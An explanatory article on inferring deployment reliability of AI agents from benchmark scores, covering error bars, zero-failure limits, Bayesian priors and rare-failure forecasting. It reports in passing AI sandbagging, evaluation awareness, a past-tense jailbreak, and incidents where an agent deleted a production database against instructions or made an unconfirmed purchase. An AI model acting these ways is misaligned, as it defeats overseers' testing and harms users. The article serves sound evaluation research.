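# Predicting the deployment reliability of AI systems from benchmark results

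## What a benchmark score says and what a reliability claim adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run under controlled conditions to measure what an AI system can do. Developers publish benchmark scores with new models, companies compare them when choosing a product, and some regulators ask for test results before or after release. All of them want to know how the system will perform once people depend on it, which the benchmark did not measure. Deployment reliability is how often and how consistently a system does its intended job in use, and how severe its failures are. A benchmark score is evidence about deployment reliability only if several assumptions hold, any of which can fail on its own.

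### A worked example and its terms

Suppose an online retailer wants a language model to run its customer service. The model would act as an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as looking up an order, reading the refund policy and issuing a refund. Before launch, the retailer tests the agent once on each of 200 benchmark tasks. In one task, a simulated customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle 40 days after buying it, but the policy allows only 30. The agent solves 180 tasks and commits no severe violation in any of the 200, such as paying a refund into a stranger's account or showing one customer another's address. After launch, it is to handle 50,000 requests a month.

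The retailer and its numbers are invented, but the design is common. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes benchmarks in which one model plays the customer while the agent handles retail or airline requests.

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output counts as a success. For the kettle, it could be a short program that searches the shop's database for a refund that should not exist. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs the model's actions. In the shop, it gives the model the refund policy and passes the model's refund order to the payment system. The score of 180 therefore measures the model and harness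 together, so a retailer that changes the harness after the test no longer has the system it tested.

Deployment is the use of a system by real users or organisations, with real consequences. For the retailer, it starts with the first real customer. The deployment distribution is the mix of requests, users and conditions in deployment, and how often each occurs. The retailer's includes many questions about late parcels, a few about damaged goods, a rush in December, and some customers who write in a second language. A failure rate is the share of uses in which a specified kind of failure occurs. The kind has to be specified because the same agent can leave one request in ten unsolved and leak an address once in a million.

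These terms fit into one line of arithmetic. Let *w* be the share of requests that belong to a given type, and *f* the probability that the agent fails on a request of that type in use. Then

failure rate in deployment = sum over all types of (*w* × *f*).

Like a reliability estimate, a benchmark score is a weighted average over tasks, but it is calculated from different inputs. Each of the 200 tasks counts equally, however often customers need it done. The score uses the result of a single attempt instead of the probability of success, and the grader's verdict instead of what happened to the customer.

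Even a correct failure rate measures only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to divide agent reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, which they define only as keeping the severity of failures within bounds. An average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file. They cite three incidents: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. By their account, internal assessments had rated each system capable. We can't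 calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how often the systems were used, but such failures would barely change an average success rate.

### Why benchmarks are in use all the same

Testers can't try a system on every input it will receive, so they need a stand-in. Nguyen (2026) says in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that benchmarks are valuable as that stand-in if their tasks capture enough of the structure of real use to predict performance in it.

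The practical case for a test suite is strong. A code grader is fast, costs little to run, and always gives the same output the same grade. The retailer can run its 200 tasks, change one line of the agent's instructions and run them again, without exposing customers to either version. Because both versions face the same tasks, a difference between them does not come from one having had easier customers. Anthropic reports that teams with a test suite can upgrade to a new model in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing. It also finds that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is a vendor's experience with its own products and customers, without a controlled comparison.

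A live trial would give better evidence about real customers, but its failures would affect them. Benchmark results are available earlier. How repeatable they are depends on how testers run and report the benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards institute NIST opened for comment until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

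### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a system's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. The report is a synthesis by more than 100 experts, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It gives three reasons for the gap.

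Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates the score. In some experiments, models have also scored below their ability, which is called sandbagging.

Benchmark performance alone is also a poor guide to behaviour among real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. Across more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses.

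The remaining reason is that no test before release can anticipate every way a system can fail. For example, a model trained to refuse a harmful request could comply when someone put the same request in the past tense.

In the warm-model study, the usual benchmarks missed errors that a different test could have caught, since researchers found them by experiment. This finding is slightly narrower than Bengio and colleagues' conclusion that some harms surface only in deployment. These cases of good scores alongside bad behaviour show that inferring reliability from scores can fail, but not how often or by how much. The report finds that benchmarks often seem to overstate practical usefulness, but they can also understate it. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. The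 report's evidence dates from before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but the reasons it gives for the overstatement concern how tests relate to actual use, which higher scores do not change.

### Five steps from a score to use

Researchers in educational testing faced this problem long before AI researchers did. According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), the measurement theorist Michael Kane argued that anyone who uses a test score makes at least three inferences: that the scoring is sound, that the result generalises, and that it extrapolates beyond the test. Researchers working on the TOEFL, an English-language exam, later identified six. Kane saw validity as a property of a score's interpretation, so the same test can be valid for one purpose but not for another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea to machine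 learning, where evaluators must state the inference they intend to make and the conditions under which it would hold. For the retailer's agent, the inference has five steps.

The first step of the inference is from the tested sample to all tasks of that kind. The same people, following the same rules, could have written a different 200 tasks, and the agent might have solved 173 of those, or 186. NIST, the US standards institute, has a report on how to estimate this wider "generalized accuracy" with statistical models. It tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the uncertainty in this step but does little to reduce it in the rest of the inference.

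An agent that solves 180 of the tasks in one run might solve those same 180 every time and always fail the other 20, or it might have a 90% chance of solving each task. Both kinds of agent score about 180 per run, but only the second can succeed on a request one day and fail on the same request the next. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes the general point that two agents with identical mean accuracy can differ substantially in how consistent their outputs are.

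The tasks also change in deployment. Customers send different requests, in different proportions, from those the benchmark's writers imagined, which statisticians call distribution shift. The policy may not settle some of these requests, even if the writers made sure that it settles every case in the benchmark.

A reliability claim also requires that a scored success be a useful outcome. The grader checked that the right entry was in the database, but not whether the customer understood the decision or wrote again the next morning. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used configurations of agent benchmarks and found that no one had assessed the validity of the judging stage for any of them in a form that the paper's model could quantify. It concludes that a score of 82% does not mean the agent has 82% of the intended capability.

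Finally, a model has to behave in use as it does in a test. Even with identical requests and a perfect grader, its behaviour can differ because it may recognise signs of a test and respond to them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. If that changes an agent's behaviour, the other four steps rely on observations that don't reflect how it behaves in use.

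Evidence for each step separately may still not add up to evidence for the whole. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, puts the principle as a formula, in which *Warr* stands for "has enough support for the declared use" and *C₂ ∘ C₁* for the inference that runs through *C₁* and then *C₂*:

*Warr(C₁)* and *Warr(C₂)* do not imply *Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)*.

Suppose the benchmark supports a claim about simulated refund requests, and a separate study shows that the shop's staff catch most bad refunds in a sample of their own cases. Both findings can be right, but they can't be combined if the staff reviewed the work of human colleagues and the agent makes different kinds of mistakes, because the study didn't test whether staff catch those mistakes. Reynolds proposes that evaluators check whether findings they combine concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and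 period. As a warning, he cites legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (fabricated content) because of how they had built them. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds's argument is conceptual, and he identifies where combining findings may fail without estimating how often it does.

### Five claims of rising strength

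How much of this inference a buyer needs depends on what the buyer wants to claim. Each claim in the table requires stronger evidence than the one before it.

| Claim | The retailer's version | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System A is better than system B | The new agent solves more requests than the old one | (starting point) |
| Failures will rise or fall | Wrong refunds will become rarer after the switch | Knowledge of what else changes with the switch |
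| The rate will lie within a stated factor | Unsolved requests will be within a factor of two of 10%, so between 5% and 20% | A level, where an order was enough before |
| The rate is below a stated limit | Fewer than one request in 10,000 will end in a severe violation | Confidence about the worst plausible rate |
| The system is safe for this use | The agent may issue refunds without review | All serious kinds of failure, their severity, and a standard of acceptable harm |

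A new customer service agent can rank above the old one on a benchmark and still make more errors of some kinds in deployment. It may solve more requests overall but issue more wrong refunds, because it attempts cases that the old agent passed to a person. Customers may also bring it harder problems once it starts solving them.

Even when a higher score indicates that reliability has improved, it doesn't show by how much. If a score rises from 85% to 90%, failures in use might drop by a third or hardly at all. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a similar limit when it built a price index for AI services on a capability scale derived from benchmark scores. The scale rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.88) and tracked two external criteria. Yet six of the nine anchor benchmarks that could be tested worked differently for models from different release years.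 The paper concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments".

A forecast can be accurate within a factor of two and still not show whether the violation rate is below a limit. If the retailer expects one severe violation in 15,000 requests, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 30,000 to one in 7,500, and a limit of one in 10,000 falls within that range. Supporting a limit doesn't always require an accurate forecast, so the order of the claims is not strictly logical. A very long run without a violation can support a limit even if the true rate remains uncertain by a factor of a hundred. A limit always requires evidence about the highest plausible violation rates, which a best estimate does not provide.

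Showing that a system is safe for a particular use takes more than meeting any single limit. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would look good even for an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The retailer's clean record also covers only the violations that its grader could detect, in tasks that somebody thought to write. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. The retailer's safety case would have to cover things that no benchmark task contains, such as the largest refund the agent may pay on its own, which requests go straight to a person, and how quickly the staff can reverse a mistake.

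## How much a finite test can show about failure rates

Suppose the retailer's 200 test tasks were a random sample of the requests that customers will send after launch. No real benchmark is a sample of this kind, but the assumption isolates the uncertainty that comes from the size of the test. Even then, 200 tasks would give very little information about severe violations, although they would give a fair estimate of the share of requests the agent will solve.

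### The margin of error around a score

Count a solved task as 1 and an unsolved task as 0, and let *p* be the probability that the agent solves a randomly drawn task. A result lies 1 − *p* above the average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

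If *n* results are independent, their variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*). The score is the total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*² and leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true *p*:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 180 solved tasks out of 200, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of such tests produce a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true success rate, so the retailer can report 90%, plus or minus 4 points. The agent would leave between 2,900 and 7,100 of 50,000 monthly requests unsolved. Halving that range would take four times as many tasks.

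Error bars are textbook statistics, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that most published scores for language models still lacked them. He treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a "super-population", a hypothetical and infinite set of questions. The standard error measures how much the score would vary from one draw to another. Since benchmark writers write the questions that occur to them rather than drawing them at random, the standard error is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

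The retailer may have too few tasks to show even that one system is better than another. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' scores question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and the shared difficulty cancels out. In his example, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third when the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a three-point difference four times out of five still takes about 970 questions, even if the models' answers involve no randomness. With random answers and 198 questions, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect that often is 13.2 points, or 7.5 points if each model answers every question ten times. In Miller's example, questions of every difficulty are equally common. This produces more variance than there would be for an agent that solves 90% of its tasks, so the retailer could detect somewhat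 smaller differences.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula needs independent results, and benchmark tasks often come in families. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. To account for this, Miller adds a term for every pair of questions from the same family, or cluster:

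(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/*n*²) × sum over pairs of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*).

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two questions in one cluster, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When two scores fall on the same side of the average, the product of their deviations is positive, so the standard error grows if this usually happens within clusters. On DROP, Miller found that accounting for clusters raised the standard error for Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so this threefold increase means the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, the error rose by only 10%.

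The retailer might have written its 200 tasks by taking 40 situations and writing five versions of each, one about a kettle, another about a toaster, and so on. If the agent always solves either all five versions of a situation or none, the test provides only 40 independent observations, and the margin of error is 9 points instead of 4.

Running the same tasks again is cheaper than writing new ones, but it helps only with part of the uncertainty. If the agent attempts each of *n* tasks *K* times, the variance of the average score is

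(variance between tasks + average variance within a task/*K*)/*n*.

The variance between tasks reflects how much they differ in difficulty, and the variance within a task reflects how much the agent's results differ from run to run. An agent with a 90% chance on every task has only the variance within tasks, so ten runs of 200 tasks are as informative as 2,000 different tasks. If the agent always solves the same 180 tasks and fails the other 20, the standard error stays at 2.1 points no matter how many runs are added. Real agents fall between these two cases. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulties, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses the same two-level model and concentrates on the number of runs because the number of questions in a benchmark is usually fixed.

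Evaluators can also make a model's answers repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Miller advises against using this to reduce noise. On a true-or-false question, a 60% chance of answering correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. In his example, this triples the variance between questions, which rerunning the test cannot reduce.

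Whether that variance matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on one fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider population of similar items. If an agent always solves the same 180 of the 200 tasks, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 4 points either way. The retailer needs the generalized figure because its customers' requests will differ from the benchmark tasks.

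The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a purchasing decision. NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy might differ significantly while their generalized accuracy did not. The usual calculation gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues' preferred method, a generalized linear mixed model, also estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. It gives narrower margins for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

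### The limit after zero failures

The standard error is useless for severe violations. The agent committed none in 200 tasks, so the estimated rate is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 200 clean tasks cannot prove that violations are impossible.

Instead, the retailer can work out which violation rates would make such a clean test surprising. If the agent commits a violation with probability *p* on each request, independently of the others, it gets through *n* requests without one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

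(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Violations this would allow in 50,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.5% | 750 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

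The clean test is therefore compatible with 750 severe violations a month. The agent may well be far safer than that, but the retailer can't tell from 200 tasks. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 failure-free trials, 150 times as many as it ran.

A sufficiently safe agent could easily fail such a test. If its true violation rate were one in 20,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a violation. Even at one in 100,000, it would fail about a quarter of the time. An agent that commits one violation may still be within the limit, but a test that allows for one violation needs about 47,000 trials.

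Rerunning the 200 tasks 150 times would produce 30,000 results, but they wouldn't be 30,000 independent trials. Suppose the agent reveals an address only when two customers have the same name. If none of the tasks involves two such customers, the retailer will never see the failure, however often it reruns the tasks. Real customers would send 30,000 requests within about 18 days of launch, which would provide the evidence. But those customers would bear the risk, and someone would have to check every request for violations.

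### Aircraft software and driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to certifying aircraft software, where the permitted failure rates are far lower. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average, and if they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years for the first failure.

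Butler and Finelli assume that the probability of failure per input is constant, that the test reproduces real operating conditions, and that testers see only the program's inputs and outputs. They argue that even more testing would be necessary if that probability changed over time. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly, unlike a flight-control system, which processes ten or more inputs a second. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test would take 1.32 years. They consider even that optimistic, since slow systems usually need longer for each input and someone also has to check whether the output was right.

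The retailer's agent is closer to this exception than to a flight-control system. It receives about one request a minute, the retailer can test many copies in parallel, and the limit of one in 10,000 is lenient by aviation standards. Butler and Finelli's conclusion that testing is infeasible therefore doesn't apply here, although the retailer still has the work of checking the outputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record implies about the next period of use. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, that testing is representative of use, and that the observer begins with no opinion about the rate. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time *t* is then

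*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. If we count requests instead of hours, the retailer's agent has even odds of handling its next 200 requests without a severe violation, but only a 0.4% chance of handling its next 50,000 without one.

There is more than one way to represent having no prior opinion about a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini's formula treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand. Another standard choice gives more weight to low rates, which raises the chance of surviving as long again from 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the choice is debatable, but argue that it can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In the retailer's case, the alternative raises the chance of a clean month only from 0.4% to about 6%.

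A clean test record also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long failure-free run afterward to be confident in the repaired system. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In their data from one command and control system, testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. If the retailer finds a violation and rewrites the agent's instructions, it has to restart its count of violation-free tests.

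*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applies the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would be expected over 8.8 billion miles.

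The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk, so a mile on an empty motorway counts as much as a mile past a school. It also treats the human death rate as known exactly. A larger fleet would finish in fewer years but would have to drive just as many miles. The number of miles depends heavily on the kind of failure. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, so a fleet could show that it was no worse than human drivers on injuries with about 4 million injury-free miles. The number also depends on the standard of proof. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million.

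### What earlier evidence can contribute

The zero-failure limit is based only on the test, but a buyer usually knows something about a system before testing it. The retailer may have run an earlier version of the agent for a year, or know how often the developer's upgrades have caused trouble. Bayesian inference is a way to combine such knowledge with the test result. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and this distribution is called the prior. The assessor then raises or lowers each rate's probability according to how likely the test result would be at that rate. The updated distribution is called the posterior.

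In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, a prior works like additional testing. If the retailer's earlier evidence is equivalent to 20,000 failure-free requests, it needs only 10,000 more to reach the 30,000 that support an upper limit of one failure in 10,000 requests. The retailer can count the earlier evidence this way if it applies to the new agent.

If the predecessor's record doesn't apply to the new agent, a small test probably won't reveal that. Suppose the retailer credits the new agent with 30,000 failure-free requests based on that record, but an upgrade has raised the true violation rate to one in 1,000. The new agent has an 82% chance of completing 200 test tasks without a violation. If it does, the retailer's calculated confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 rises from 95.0% to 95.1%. The agent would then commit about 50 violations in the first month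 on average, when the retailer's limit is five. The retailer would correct its estimate after seeing these violations, but by then they would have reached customers.

Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and they doubt that a developer's good record provides one. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion about the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes, the chance of failure is still one in seven. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

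Another way to arrive at a low estimated failure rate is to multiply the failure rates of two safeguards. Suppose the agent orders a wrong refund once in 100 requests, and a second model that reviews its orders misses one wrong refund in 100. The product is one in 10,000, and the retailer could estimate each rate with far fewer than 30,000 trials. But the multiplication is valid only if the reviewer is no worse on the requests the agent gets wrong. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes another's more likely. A request that is hard for the agent may also be hard for the reviewer, so the retailer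 has to test the two together.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, which is much more than most assessors can honestly claim to know. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only part of it. The assessor states the beliefs that evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), this is the lowest value, over all those priors, of

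*P*(failure rate ≤ *b* | *n* demands without failure),

where *b* is the limit that the assessor wants to support and a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act.

Suppose the retailer is 90% confident before testing that its agent's violation rate is at most one in 100,000, and has no further beliefs about it. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 100,000, the highest rate allowed there. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where the agent breaches the limit but is as likely as possible to pass the test anyway. After *n* failure-free requests, the retailer's confidence is at least

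0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

After 200 requests, this confidence is 90.2%, barely above the initial 90%. It reaches 95% after about 8,300 requests, little more than a quarter of the 30,000 that the zero-failure limit requires. With a prior confidence of 50%, reaching 95% takes about 32,700 requests, more than the zero-failure limit requires.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that the conservative result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the assumption of independent trials and applies the method to tests whose results may be related, as they would be for the retailer's kettle and toaster tasks.

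The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it takes the stated beliefs as given. If the retailer's 90% is too high, that error carries over into the result. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a retailer starting from no opinion would need eight comparable agents in a row with violation rates of at most one in 100,000 to justify that figure. Showing this for a single agent by the zero-failure limit takes about 300,000 requests without a violation, or six months of the shop's traffic. Testing eight agents one after another would take four years, and the results would support the 90% for a ninth agent only if it resembled them.

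Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on such a low failure rate in software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that never let assessors assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The shop could set its payment system to return money only to the account that paid, even if the agent tells it to do otherwise.

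## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The zero-failure limit is the same whether the agent was nowhere near a violation or avoided one by luck. Testers would learn more from the same number of clean results if they could measure how close the agent came to a violation on each request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses such measurements to forecast failures that never occurred in the test.

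Forecasts of rare failures start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a model's response to it shows a given behaviour. Models generate words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal 999 times can get a harmful answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, it complied at least once with 74%. A test with one response per query would have recorded most of those requests as safe.

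### From ten near misses to a forecast

Suppose the retailer draws 1,000 customer requests at random and can calculate the probability that each one leads the agent to reveal another customer's address. The riskiest request has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth riskiest 10⁻⁶, so the agent would almost certainly pass a test that ran each request once. The retailer wants to know the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 or 100,000 requests.

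Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).

The score rises with *p*, and every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%. They then take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each one is. About one request in 1,000 is as risky as the top one, and about one in 100 is as risky as the tenth. Through these ten points they fit a straight line by least squares,

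ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*. The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Then *S*(*Q*(*n*)) is 1/*n*, whose logarithm is −ln *n*, and so

−ln *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, which gives *Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign before *b*, which doesn't follow from the preceding step. With that sign, the retailer's one-in-1,000 request would have an elicitation probability of 99%, although the line was drawn through 10⁻⁴. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct sign.

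Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln *p* = *e*^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. In the retailer's test, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, between the one-in-100 and the one-in-1,000 request. The forecast assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase.

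| Requests | −ln *p* of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of *S* becomes a straight line at high scores. The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with language model training, where error falls as a power law with the amount of computation, since picking the worst of *n* queries is also a kind of optimisation. The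 analogy is a reason to try their Gumbel-tail method, but the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

A forecast from so few points is also sensitive to each of them. If the retailer's riskiest request had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a line through the two points would give a forecast of 0.03% instead of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 requests. A tenfold change in one measurement would change the forecast by a factor of 50. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

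### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, and a buyer could confuse them easily.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. For the retailer's 50,000 monthly requests, the line gives a worst-query risk of about 1%. This is the chance that the agent leaks an address on the month's riskiest request, not the chance that it leaks one at any point in the month.

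Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the retailer finds the *n* at which the line reaches that threshold and takes 1/*n*. About one request in 51,000 would have at least a 1% chance of causing a leak, and one in 2.6 million at least a 10% chance. This measure suits failures that a particular request triggers routinely, which an attacker could exploit by repeating that request.

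Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of *n* responses shows the behaviour when the model responds once to each query:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

The aggregate risk is closest to what the retailer wants to know. If the line holds, this risk is about 6% in a month and 55% in a year of 600,000 requests, even though the riskiest single request of that year would have only a 5% chance of causing a leak. About nine tenths of the aggregate risk comes from requests riskier than any the retailer would expect to see in a test of 1,000, so the estimate depends mostly on the extrapolated part of the line.

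### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to give a particular harmful answer. For worst-query risk, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the measured maximum. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries as well as the riskiest.

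| Measure | Mean error of the Gumbel-tail method, in powers of ten | Mean error of the log-normal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some large misses must have raised the average. For forecasts about 10,000 queries, increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the mean error from a factor of about 140 to about 20. The gap between the methods is widest for behaviour frequency, because a moderate error in the height of the tail becomes a very large error in how often queries cross a threshold.

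The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, reporting that 86% of misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, repeats this figure. Neither identifies the measure. The 90,000 matches the largest worst-query test, but 900 is not among the test sizes listed for that experiment. The 72% figure is safer to cite because it clearly refers to worst-query risk across all the settings.

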